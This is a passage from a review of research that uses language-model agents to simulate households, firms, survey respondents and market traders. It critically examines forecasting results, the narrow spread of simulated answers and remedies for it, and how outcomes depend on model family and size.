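Lin and colleagues removed parts of the first version one at a time and measured the error over a recent US period, different from the 75 months. The full system had a mean absolute error of 1.36 points over that period.

| Part removed | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.36 |
| Extension from the core to the wider population | 2.03 |
| Blending with last month's official value | 2.53 |
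| Economic data and news | 3.35 |
| Detailed personas | 3.48 |

Both the personas and the news seem to matter more than the blending, which is the best argument for simulating households at all. It is hard to understand why raising the wider population from 25,000 to 250,000, with the core fixed at 5,000, cut the error from 6.10 to 1.72. Sampling noise can't explain the drop, because the answers score 0, 100 or 200, and with 25,000 households the noise in the final index would be about half a point at most. The paper attributes the gain to better coverage of demographic groups, but the extra households only draw from shares that the core has already set.

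The first version also reported that the simulated index forecasts housing activity better than the official index does, raising the share of variance explained one month ahead by 0.055. The comparison was uneven because, as written, one equation includes the official index twice, which adds nothing, while the other includes both the official and the simulated index. Adding a variable can't lower the share of variance an equation explains in the data it was fitted to. The revised version compares equations with the same number of variables.

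### The revised version

The revision addresses several of these objections. It covers 147 months, from July 2014 to September 2026, uses a newer model, gpt-6-luna, and includes "same as last month" among its baseline forecasts. Its simulated US households are drawn from the Michigan survey's respondents. Each one compares two undated descriptions of the economy and reports whether things have got better or worse. The forecast adds the simulated change to last month's official value, which now gets full weight, so the households improve the forecast only if they help predict the change.

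The simulated households forecast modestly better than assuming "same as last month", with a root mean square error of 3.69 points against 4.20, a reduction of 12%. The same language model had an error of 4.29 when asked for a forecast directly with the same information and no households, so simulating the population adds some accuracy. The 147 months tested include the 102 that the researchers used to choose their settings, so the improvement is somewhat overstated.

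Results that Lin and colleagues report for months of different sizes show where the advantage lies. Combined into thirds by how far the index moved, the root mean square errors are:

| Months, by size of the official change | Simulation | Same as last month |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | 1.69 | 1.08 |
| Middle third | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| Largest third | 5.53 | 6.65 |

All of the simulation's gain over the "same as last month" forecast comes from the months with the largest moves. But splitting months by size of move favours that forecast in quiet months, because it is nearly right whenever little happens. It is fairer to choose months without looking at the outcome. Lin and colleagues ranked months by movements in share prices, petrol, unemployment, inflation and the amount of economic news. In the ten most eventful months, the simulation's error was 3.48, compared with 7.83 for "same as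 last month". The simulation's advantage also grows over longer horizons, with an error of 6.78 six months ahead, compared with 8.45.

The revision also tests whether the simulation reproduces differences between groups. Over 20 eventful months, the correlation between the simulated and real gaps was 0.55 for Republicans and Democrats, 0.71 for shareholders and others, 0.56 for graduates and people with no more than high school, and only 0.21 for the top and bottom thirds by income. The weak result for income matters for policy because the first version had reported that the poorest quarter of households were the most sensitive to price shocks and to news about government spending. The simulation seems reasonable for judging how a shock will move national confidence, but doubtful for estimating how much harder it will hit the poor.

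### Purchasing managers after the cutoff

The same approach suits the purchasing managers' index, which is also calculated from survey answers. Managers say whether new orders, production, employment, deliveries and inventories have improved, stayed the same or got worse. The score for each item is the percentage who answered "improved" plus half the percentage who answered "the same". If 25% report more orders and 60% no change, the score for orders is 55. The headline figure is the average of the five scores.

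In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, written rules first use data available by the 21st of the month to update the five conditions at each simulated firm. A language model playing the firm's purchasing manager then answers the survey. The model's configured cutoff is October 2023, which leaves 32 months of clean test data, many more than were available for consumer confidence.

| November 2023 to June 2026 | Mean absolute error | Direction of change right | Right side of 50 |
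|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.892 | 17 of 29 | 28 of 32 |
| Fixed thresholds instead of the language model | 0.940 | 19 of 29 | 28 of 32 |
| Market consensus | 0.922 | 15 of 29 | 29 of 32 |
| Same as last month | 0.894 | – | 27 of 32 |

The simulation beat last month's value by a tiny margin and the consensus by a larger one. Zhang and colleagues attribute both margins to the simulated survey process, and they point to the direction of change, which the simulation got right in two more months than the consensus did. A version that uses fixed thresholds to turn each firm's condition into answers got the direction right in two more months than the simulation. In the earlier test window, January 2022 to October 2023, the consensus beat the simulation on both error and direction, although an average of the two forecasts was slightly better than either.

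The forecasts are probably about as accurate as last month's value because they stay close to it. The researchers tuned a "change scale" beforehand and set it to 0.23. If this multiplies the simulated change before the program adds it to last month's figure, as the name suggests, a simulated rise of two points becomes a forecast rise of less than half a point, and the managers' answers can move the forecast only slightly.

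The simulated firms did badly when they had to produce the level of the index themselves, with a mean absolute error of 4.87 points on data from 2019 to 2021, compared with 1.95 for the version that forecasts the change. In that second version, removing the news changed the error by 0.005 points, and giving every firm the same persona changed it by 0.009. Replacing the language model's answers with a deterministic rule lowered the error slightly, to 1.90. So far, the evidence gives no reason to prefer a language model to a rule for this index.

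### Car buyers and a corrected result

The results of the German car market simulation are not a test on unseen data, because the simulated shares were corrected with official registrations. BYD's simulated monthly share has a correlation of 0.95 with its real share, and Tesla's simulated share follows the real decline and rebound with a correlation of 0.76.

The simulation has too few buyers to have produced much of this. It has 600 consumers over 43 months, so if each buys one car, about 14 buy in a typical month, and one purchase moves a brand's monthly share by about seven percentage points. BYD's average share of 0.51% comes to about three cars across all 41 months with official data, which is too few to produce a smooth rise.

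The correction uses a "pseudo-count" of 30, a standard method that adds imaginary observations to the actual ones, split in the proportions of some reference. If the reference here is the official registrations, the 30 imaginary purchases outweigh the 14 simulated ones by about two to one, and the result is then smoothed further. The corrected result would then come mostly from the registrations, and the behaviour of the 14 simulated buyers could not explain most of it. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless present the case as a reusable template for tracing a brand's movements back to individual constraints and influences.

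### Prices in laboratory markets

Experimental economists have run laboratory markets with human participants for decades. These markets give a cleaner comparison than national statistics because the researcher knows exactly what each participant saw.

In one kind of experiment, participants repeatedly forecast a price that depends on their average forecast. Suppose the price equals 3 plus 0.95 times that average. An average forecast of 60 then produces a price of 60, but if everybody expects 70, the price is 69.5, so their forecast looks almost correct. This is positive feedback, as in a share market, where people who expect a rise buy and push the price up. If the price instead equals 117 minus 0.95 times the average forecast, 60 is still the stable price, but a forecast of 70 gives a price of 50.5, and participants learn quickly that they were wrong. This is negative feedback, as in farming,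 where farmers who expect a high price plant more and push the price down. People settle near the stable price under negative feedback and tend to drift or swing around it under positive feedback.

In a 2025 study, del Rio-Chanona and others replaced the participants with language models. With a memory of the last three rounds and a high temperature, the models reproduced the broad difference between the two kinds of market. Like people's forecasts, theirs were not perfectly rational, but they varied less between participants than people's did.

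Simulations reproduce price bubbles less well. In a classic experiment, participants trade an asset whose true value they can work out from the instructions, and human groups often bid the price far above that value before it crashes. Henning and others (2025) ran this kind of market with language models as the traders. The models priced the asset near its true value, formed only muted bubbles, and used less varied strategies than people do. These two shortcomings are probably related, because a bubble needs some traders who overpay or expect others to, and a market of similar, sensible traders has few of them. A regulator who tested a rule against crashes on such agents might conclude that no rule was needed.

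Simulations have also been compared with real auctions. Since 2018, China has bought many medicines through national tenders, in which companies bid to supply large volumes at a price below a ceiling. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier simulation of these tenders. Simulated companies driven by a language model identified the historical winners with 66% accuracy, only slightly better than those following written rules, at 64%. Those that had learned by trial and error to raise their profits reached 75%. For firms in a repeated tender, profit may be a better guide to behaviour than what a language model has learned from text.

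### Models built to choose

Language models give a narrow spread of answers, so researchers have tried other kinds of model in the same role. Saxena and colleagues tested whether decision models, which give a probability for each option, match people more closely. They compared ten decision models with eight language models on a household survey, five economic games and a hiring experiment.

The researchers scored typical behaviour and the spread of behaviour separately, and the two scores can disagree sharply. For typical behaviour, they drew one answer from the model and one from a person and measured how often the model's answer was the more common one among people. Suppose 60% of people choose A, 30% B and 10% C. A model that always answers A scores 40%, because its answer is more common whenever the person chooses B or C. A second person drawn from the same group would score only 27%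 on average (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1). The model therefore scores higher than a real person, even though it never gives the answers that 40% of people choose. For spread, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance or the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The survey asked 1,000 US households how they would react to an unexpected 10% rise or fall in earnings, with seven possible answers. The four decision models that lead general benchmarks all diverged less from the human answers than any language model did. Most of the language models had divergences between 1.22 and 2.47, compared with 0.66 for a program that gives each answer the same probability. On typical answers, neither kind of model was consistently closer.

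In the games, which measure traits such as generosity, trust and willingness to take risks, the leading decision models matched the spread of human choices better than the language models did in 79 of 80 comparisons, though the language models were better at picking the typical choice.

The hiring experiment is the most directly relevant to markets. Real applicants to a call centre chose between a standard office job and one with a different arrangement, such as working from home, at wages that the experimenters varied. The share choosing each job shifted gradually as the wage gap changed. The leading decision models reproduced this gradual shift, but the language models switched abruptly from one job to the other. This would affect the totals in a simulated labour market, because small changes in pay would have no effect until the wage gap reached the switching point, when nearly everyone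 would switch at once.

These are single choices, and a model that matches them could go wrong over many rounds in which each choice affects the next. These decision models also did not learn from this human data.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, trained the small model in S²-MAS on answers of the kind it has to predict. On 240,458 records not used in training, it chose the recorded answer 74.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for always giving the most common training answer to each question. On the F1 measure, which gives rarer answers more influence, the model scores 38.4% and this baseline 32.2%. Knowing a household's circumstances evidently helps, but the question alone is enough to predict most of the answers the model gets right.

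In one example of the ledger, a household earns 6,000 yuan a month, spends 5,300 and has 3,000 in cash. It may finance a 20,000-yuan purchase over 24 months at 5% interest. After the first month it has 3,700 yuan. Equal instalments would come to about 877 yuan a month, but the household has only 700 to spare. Without spending cuts, its cash would run out during the 21st instalment. The simulation covers 12 months, so it would record the purchase and the extra consumption but not the shortfall.

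Li and colleagues gave this choice to 12 million simulated households, with and without larger purchase plans and credit limits, and found that consumption varied mainly because some households switched from postponing the purchase to making it. No real experiment of that size exists for comparison.

They compared a larger version of their model with the recorded annual spending of 1,060 households. Its mean absolute error was 3.4% lower than that of a benchmark in which every household plans its spending perfectly rationally, but its average forecast was 19.7% below what the households actually spent. An error that households share does not cancel out when their spending is added up, so total consumption in an economy of these simulated households would be about a fifth too low.

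## Why do simulated populations vary less than real ones?

A language model's answers vary less across simulated people than real people's answers do, often even when the average is about right. Researchers call this variance collapse. For example, simulated traders who are all sensible rarely form a bubble, and simulated households that all underspend drag down a whole economy.

### Right on average, too alike

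Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, found an early and extreme case of low variation when they tried to reproduce the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that a crowd's median guess is often close to the truth although most individual guesses are not. In the classic example, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their median was off by less than 1%, while the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds.

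Aher and colleagues had language models answer ten general-knowledge questions as a series of people who differed only in surname and title. With the newest models of the time, including GPT-4, the median answer was exactly right for every question, and at least half of the simulated people gave that exact answer. Most of them knew, for example, that aluminium melts at 660 °C. Earlier GPT models did not seem to do this, so Aher and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training that makes models more truthful. They named the effect "hyper-accuracy distortion", and a comparison of medians alone would miss it.

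In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the age, race, income, party and other traits of 7,530 real respondents to a US election survey. For each respondent, the model rated social and political groups 30 times on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings were close to the real ones and put the groups in nearly the same order.

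Bisbee and colleagues compared real and simulated people on how much more warmly partisans rate their own side than the other. The standard deviation of this gap was 31.4 points among real people and 16.1 among simulated ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the growth in the gap since 2012, a survey would need 129 people based on the real data, but only 16 based on the simulated data. The narrower spread alone would reduce the number to about 35, and the rest of the drop comes from the simulation overstating the growth. A survey of 16 people would detect the real growth only about 15% of the time.

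Both studies used models that are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. *SimBench* scores a model's distribution of answers Q against the human distribution P and against U, in which every answer is equally likely:

score = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

TV is total variation distance. A perfect match scores 100, and treating all answers as equally likely scores 0. The five-point example in which both means were 3 would score −100, because its simulated answers are twice as far from the real ones as the uniform distribution U is. In practice, the benchmark divides by the average distance over a whole dataset. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten scored below zero.

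In 2026, *Plausible but Not Valid* tested 37 models on two questionnaires about work. For the median model, the standard deviation of the answers was 55% of the human value on one questionnaire and 47% on the other.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, show that we need to check more than the overall spread. They built 14,000 simulated respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with the real participants' answers.

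| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the persona (all human variance = 1) | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Share of the group's own variance explained by the persona | 19% | 70% | 73% |
| Effective number of dimensions in the 15 answers | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

Dividing the first row by the second gives a rough figure for the total variance, about 0.9 of the human value for Gemini and 0.6 for GPT-5-mini. Gemini's total is close to the human value because two errors roughly cancel. Differences between profiles are about three times too large, while differences among people with the same profile are only about a third of what they should be. The last row means that the simulated answers follow fewer independent patterns than human answers do. A few of a simulated person's opinions are enough to guess most of the others, so too few simulated people have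 unusual mixtures of views.

The spread may be narrower still once agents interact. *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026), which simulates how trust and social networks form, reports that its agents' responses varied one-twentieth as much as those of real populations. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports 20 to 300 times less variation. Reading each other's messages could also make agents more alike, but neither figure separates this effect from how little the agents varied to begin with.

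### Where the variety goes

A language model tends to give the answer that is most typical of the person described. In one game, each player picks a number, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows that GPT-4 picked the popular human choices of 33, 50 and 66 but far too few of the numbers in between. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), several models reproduced which brands shoppers prefer under different promotions, with correlations above 0.85. But when asked whether the shopper would buy at all, most models either gave answers that did not vary or got the pattern across promotions backwards.

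Wu and colleagues attribute this "average persona" to training on text prediction, which rewards common expressions over rare ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that predicted text perfectly would produce rare answers exactly as often as people do. *SimBench* attributes more of the effect to post-training. Training on text prediction heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something people do write, so the model has to keep some probability on minority answers. Training on ratings has no such penalty, so a model can do very well by giving the same highly rated answer every time.

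The evidence for this comes from comparing 13 base models with their post-trained versions. On questions where nearly everyone agrees, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as people disagreed more and vanished at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, where 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means the answers split evenly. On a yes-or-no question, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. On the most divided questions, the base models scored higher. Over all questions, post-training added an estimated 6.5 points directly, probably because the models follow instructions better, and took away 1.7 by narrowing the answers.

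Post-training may also remove particular kinds of people from simulated populations. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, warn that a model trained to be harmless may avoid aggressive behaviour, so a simulation of radicalization could miss plausible but disastrous outcomes. *SimBench* found that even the best models were often worse than U on questions about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs. Undoing the safety training does not reliably solve the problem. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) compared ordinary models with versions stripped of that training, and found that accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points for one model and 2.3 for another, and hardly changed for a third.

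Part of the collapse comes from the personas rather than the language models. A persona lists a few traits and leaves out most of what makes people differ. In Suchecki and Florès's data, the persona explains 19% of the variance in real answers, so a method that gave every profile its exact average answer would lose the other 81%. The standard deviation of its answers would be about 0.44 times the human one (√0.19). The cross-survey study found a similar loss with a random forest, a statistical method that averages many decision trees. The variance of its predictions was 0.72 of the human variance, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 for the language models. Answers on partisan questions, which a few traits predict well, kept nearly their full spread, while answers on personal judgements collapsed under every method.

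Language models often exaggerate how much a persona's traits affect its answers. Bisbee and colleagues' simulated Democrats liked liberals more, and conservatives less, than real Democrats do, by 10 to 20 points on some ratings. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, however, changing a persona's job role or education moved the answers by about as much, on average, as the real groups differ. The exaggeration may be strongest in politics, where people write a lot about what each side thinks.

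### Why more agents do not help

In most simulations, the same language model makes every agent's decisions, so all the agents share its errors. Suchecki and Florès found in their data that each model had its own shift, which affected all its answers.

Suppose the true average is μ, and agent i answers

x_i = μ + b + e_i

Here b is the bias that all agents share, and e_i is the agent's own deviation, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of s. If the individual deviations are independent, the average of N agents misses μ by b plus the average of the e_i. Squaring this and taking the expected value gives

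expected squared error = b² + s²/N

The cross term disappears because the e_i average zero. Adding agents shrinks only the second term.

The table uses a scale from 0 to 100, an assumed bias of 5 points, and the simulated spread of 16 from Bisbee and colleagues' study. The last column is for an unbiased random sample of real people with a spread of 31.

| Number of agents or people | Typical error, simulation | Typical error, real sample |
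|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 0.03 |

If all the agents share a bias that puts the estimate off by 5 points, forty real people give a better estimate than a million agents. The large simulation also looks far more accurate than it is. With 10,000 agents, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.3 points, even though the estimate is off by 5 points. Real surveys are biased too, since some people refuse to answer, but respondents don't usually all share the same bias.

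### A crowd that never starts

A lack of variety matters once people respond to one another, though it would do little harm if agents acted independently and only the average mattered. In Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold models, the standard illustration, each person adopts something new, such as a messaging app, once a certain number of others have.

Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 10 have a threshold of 0, 20 have a threshold of 10, 30 have a threshold of 30, and 40 have a threshold of 60. The 10 people with a threshold of 0 adopt on their own. That is enough for the next 20 to adopt, which makes 30 adopters. Those are enough for the next 30, which makes 60, and then the last 40 adopt.

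The average threshold is 35. If a simulation of the town keeps that average but halves the spread, which is about what many of the survey tests found, the four thresholds become 17.5, 22.5, 32.5 and 47.5. Nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody starts and adoption stays at zero, which is the wrong result even though the average is correct.

Lost variety can also make a simulation overstate how easily a behavior spreads. Suppose 75 people in a real town have a threshold of 15 and 25 have a threshold of 95, so the average is again 35. A campaign persuades 35 of the first group to start, and adoption stops at 75. If all 100 simulated people have a threshold of 35, the same campaign leads everyone to adopt, so it looks a third more effective than it was.

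Human groups have tipping points. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers used measurable features of a group's members to predict where it would tip, and a study in which a committed minority tipped a population of language-model agents. Whether such agents tip at the same point as people depends on the spread of their thresholds.

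Some collective results depend less on differences between individuals. Schelling's board becomes segregated even when all the pieces have the same threshold. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest checking the spread most carefully when the question depends on it, as with tipping points, but researchers often don't. Of the 21 influential simulations in their review, 14 compared results with some human benchmark. All 14 checked the average, and nine also checked the spread. Nine of the 21 simulations asked questions that depend heavily on variety, and only four of those checked both.

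### What brings the variety back

Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy, but it does little to increase variation. Bisbee and colleagues used a temperature of 1, and the *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* reports that the simulated answers were on average only 40% as variable as real ones. Lower temperatures reduced the variation further, and anything above 1 produced gibberish or broken formatting. When Suchecki and Florès asked the same question repeatedly, the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among real people with the same profile.

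Raising the temperature also adds variation even where real people agree. Suppose a model gives one answer 98% of the time on two questions, and real people split 98 to 2 on the first and 70 to 30 on the second. A temperature of 2 changes the model's split to about 87 to 13 on both, which is closer to people on the second question but further from them on the first. A higher temperature has at least been used in an interacting simulation, the laboratory markets of del Rio-Chanona and others, where the models still varied less than people.

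On questions that divide people, base models reproduce more of the variety in human answers than post-trained models do. For this reason, *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) used 35 base models. But base models do worse at much else. The best one in *SimBench* scored 15.9, while its post-trained version scored 19.8. Both studies scored single answers to fixed questions, not agents that react to one another over many rounds.

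Another option is to ask a post-trained model what percentage of such people would choose each answer, and let ordinary code draw each agent's choice. *SimBench* found that this matched people better than using the model's next-token probabilities. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* likewise cites evidence that models describe a group's distribution better than they act out its members. The method restores spread with little computation, but *SimBench* tests it on one question at a time, while agents in a simulation may face the same decision repeatedly. Suppose the model estimates that 5% of people would adopt the app without waiting for others. If the program draws afresh at every step, about 95% of agents will have adopted after 60 steps, because each gets 60 chances. To avoid this, the program has to draw each agent's character once and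 keep it. Drawing answers to different questions separately also loses the links between a person's answers.

Richer personas address the missing traits. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The latest version of the study gives Claude Opus 5.5 each person's interview transcript, survey answers or both, leaving out the questions used to test the model.

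| General Social Survey questions | Demographic traits only | Interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers (standard deviation) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Answers that match the person's own | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% two weeks later |

This remedy has the strongest result of any that needs no further training. It closes a little over half of the gap in spread and makes the simulated people less stereotyped. With demographic traits alone, the model barely beat giving everyone the most common answer, which would be right 59.3% of the time. Survey answers alone improved the match almost exactly as much as interviews alone, so a researcher with good survey data may not need the interviews. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) similarly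 found that, on four scales of retirement-related attitudes, agents built from people's earlier survey answers were more diverse than agents built from demographic traits.

Richer personas did not improve predictions of choices that involve money. In five economic games with real stakes, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.29 for personas built from interviews and surveys, 0.27 for personas built from demographic traits, and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everybody. This seriously limits simulated economies, which depend on what people do. Park and colleagues also tested each simulated person alone. The method also needs real people who agree to take part, at $60 each, or about $63,000 for the whole sample.

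Fine-tuning on survey data works better when the data include the question being asked. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions. Across eight measures of distortion, it closed a median of 69% of the gap between demographic personas and people, compared with 53.5% for the prompts alone. It closed 28% when trained with only demographic traits. But in the games, the trained models gave nearly everyone the same answer.

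The gain may not carry over to new questions. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) tested Socrates-DPO, a model fine-tuned on data from social-science experiments, on outcomes it had not seen. The median spread was 0.49 times the human spread, and 28 outcomes had no variation. All of these tests again use single answers.

Mixing several models is the only one of these remedies aimed at the shared bias. If K models have biases of typical size b, and any two biases have correlation ρ, the b² in the formula becomes b² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K). With a bias of 5 points and four models whose biases are uncorrelated, the shared error falls to 2.5. If the correlation is 0.8, it falls only to 4.6, and adding more models cannot bring it below about 4.5. A high correlation is plausible because developers train their models on much the same text. Wu and colleagues also cite mixtures whose agents still settled on a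 few strategies.

The mixture also has to assign different models to different agents. When *Plausible but Not Valid* averaged the answers of its 37 models instead, the result resembled the human data less than any single model did, because averaging removed the differences between respondents. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) notes that two earlier studies of how agents form networks gave agents different personas but the same model within each simulation.

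The cooperation experiment on a network used a cruder mixture, with random agents added, in an interacting simulation. This improved only some of the group's patterns and did not improve the behaviour of the individual agents.

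## Do the results depend on the model's family, size and version?

Language models differ in size and developer, and new versions replace them every few months. Anyone who simulates a town has to pick one. If the simulated town behaves differently when only the model changes, the difference comes from the model, not from anything known about the town's people.

### Bigger models, one answer at a time

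Ziems and colleagues asked whether ordinary progress in language models, much of which comes from more computation in training, would make simulated people more realistic. They tested models against three sources of human data. For the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, the models had to reproduce the spread of answers within narrowly defined groups. For Psych-101, a large collection of psychology experiments, they had to predict a participant's next choice. For Americans' Changing Lives, which interviewed the same adults in six waves from 1986 to 2019, they had to predict a person's 2019 answers from their earlier ones.

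For each task the researchers computed a loss, an error score that falls as a model gives more probability to the answers people actually gave. They first tested 85 models with the same architecture and the same training text, from 0.2 to 12 billion parameters. The computation spent on training ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. In all three tasks the loss followed a straight line on logarithmic scales:

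log(loss) = α + β × log(computation)

Here β is negative, so each tenfold increase in computation reduces the loss by the same proportion. If β is −0.25, a tenfold increase reduces the loss to 56% of its starting value, and a hundredfold increase reduces it to 32%.

The line explained 85% of the variation in loss between models on the value survey, 97% on the experiments and 88% on the panel study. These r² values measure only how closely the models follow the line, so a family of models that all predict people poorly could still fit it perfectly.

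Ziems and colleagues tested 35 open base models from seven families, with up to 70 billion parameters, to find out how loss relates to accuracy. Their forecasts of the computation needed for higher accuracy vary a great deal between tasks. In one experiment people chose repeatedly between options with different payoffs, and the best model predicted 72% of the choices. Reaching 90% would take about 40 times more computation. On the panel study the best model got 65% of the answers right. Another 5% would take more than 1,000 times more computation, and the trend levels off at about 77%.

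One of the more hopeful forecasts, for Myanmar, looks too optimistic. The best model's predicted answers had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.48 from the real ones, and the paper estimates that 83 times more computation would bring it close to zero. This estimate subtracts 0.25 from the divergence for every tenfold increase in computation. If −0.25 is instead the β in the formula above, 83 times more computation would multiply the divergence by 0.33, leaving it at 0.16.

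### What size does not fix

A model's general ability predicts how well it simulates people much better for some populations than for others. Ziems and colleagues combined scores on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming into one measure of ability. This measure explained 60% of the differences between models in reproducing Canadian opinions, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. The relationship was stronger for places whose large cities appear more often in the training text (rank correlation 0.8).

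Scale also did little to improve predictions of some kinds of behaviour. In about a third of the psychology experiments, including studies of risk aversion, a lower loss did not reliably lead to more accurate predictions. In another experiment, where participants could use one option's payoffs to learn about the others, extra computation did not reduce the loss at all.

The researchers then trained seven models, from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, directly on the experimental data and returned to the five experiments that had most resisted improvement. Larger models did significantly better in only one, on differences in how people value future rewards. The same training produced clear gains for larger models on two experiments where scale had already helped, so a shortage of training data is not a good explanation for the failures.

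Commercial models show a similar but less consistent pattern. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) compared 18 models, from very small ones to large cloud-hosted ones, with real opinions on US policy. The larger models generally did better, but results varied widely, and they judged none of the models reliable enough for practical use. On a Chilean survey, *Emulating Public Opinion* (2025) found little difference between GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. These results all come from simulating people who answer alone.

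### From single answers to groups

Ziems and colleagues tested only base models, whereas most simulations use post-trained ones. They also tested only multiple-choice answers from one simulated person at a time, so their results do not show whether a larger model simulates a group of people more realistically.

*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of why the two questions can have different answers. Two players each choose 0 or 1 at random, then choose again after the second player has seen the first player's choice. The first player always repeats its choice. The two always match if the second player copies that choice, and never match if it does the opposite. In both cases each player picks 1 half the time, so a test that scores the players separately gives a copier and a contrarian the same score.

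Zheng and colleagues tested groups directly with 30 simulations based on classic studies of people. They ran each simulation under two or more conditions that differed in one factor, such as a penalty or what participants could see, and checked whether the group's result moved in the same direction as in the original study. The score is the share of runs that moved in the right direction minus the share that moved in the wrong direction, so guessing scores about 0. GLM-5.3, the best model, scored 0.45. Of its 150 runs, 99 moved in the right direction, 31 moved in the wrong direction, and 20 showed no difference between conditions.

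| Model | Score when asked which way the effect goes | Score in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.53 | 0.14 |

All eight models predicted the effects much better than they acted them out. The six models in the middle are too close together to rank with only 30 tasks.

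The task mattered far more than the model. With other factors set aside, the task explained about 35% of the variation in whether a run moved in the right direction, and the model explained 1.5%. Averaged over the eight models, simulations of markets, reputation and labour scored 0.53, while simulations of networks and communication scored 0.01, meaning they were wrong about as often as right. Scores also fell as the number of steps between the change and the outcome grew, for example when the outcome built up over many rounds, as it does in many agent-based models.

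The analysis does not report whether models with the same average fail on entirely different tasks, which matters to anyone choosing a model for a particular simulation.

### Three families, three populations

Mao and colleagues show such differences within a single subject, the behaviour of people who inject drugs. They tested whether the output that Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B generated for 224 personas reproduced the direction of 28 known relationships.

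Which model performs best depends on how we count relationships that can't be computed because a model gave everyone the same value. For example, nobody enrolled in treatment for drug dependence in the Claude and DeepSeek results, and nobody overdosed in the DeepSeek results. Conditional recovery is the number of correct relationships divided by the number that can be computed. Unconditional recovery divides by all 28, so a relationship that can't be computed counts as a failure.

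| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships that can be computed | 22 | 18 | 28 |
| Relationships in the right direction | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Conditional recovery | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Unconditional recovery | 64% | 46% | 68% |
| Right when asked directly | 93% | 89% | 82% |

Claude leads on the first measure, and GPT-OSS leads on the second by a single relationship. The unconditional figure is the safer guide for most simulations, because a treatment programme can't be studied in a population where nobody is in treatment. The conditional figure helps researchers who plan to handle the constant behaviours with a written rule and want to know whether they can trust the rest.

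A model's overall ranking does not reliably show how well it reproduces a particular behaviour. In the Claude and GPT-OSS simulations, people who injected drugs more often also smoked or snorted them more often, which is the opposite of the real pattern. The correlation for GPT-OSS was 0.45. DeepSeek, the weakest model overall, was the only one with the right sign, although its correlation of −0.07 was close to zero. Across 1,000 resamples of the personas, DeepSeek's correlation was negative 98% of the time, while the other two models' correlations were never negative.

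The models also differed on the effects of homelessness. Research finds that, among people who inject drugs, those who are homeless inject more often and share syringes more. GPT-OSS's simulated people injected about 1.5 fewer times a week when homeless, and the share of their injections with a used syringe fell by about one percentage point. In a simulation of hepatitis C, losing one's home would then slightly reduce the risk of infection. Claude's simulated people injected about as often when homeless, and the share of their injections with a used syringe rose by 1.6 points.

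Mao and colleagues also had the models score 70 participants in a New York health survey for their risk of hepatitis C. The chance that a randomly chosen infected person got a higher score than an uninfected one was 85% for Claude, 83% for DeepSeek and 78% for GPT-OSS. This summary measure makes the three models look nearly interchangeable and hides the differences described above. The researchers suggest choosing a model by how well it reproduces the relationships that matter most to the planned simulation, and using rules or published estimates where no model gets them right. They have not yet shown that this leads to better epidemic forecasts.

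### One economy, several models

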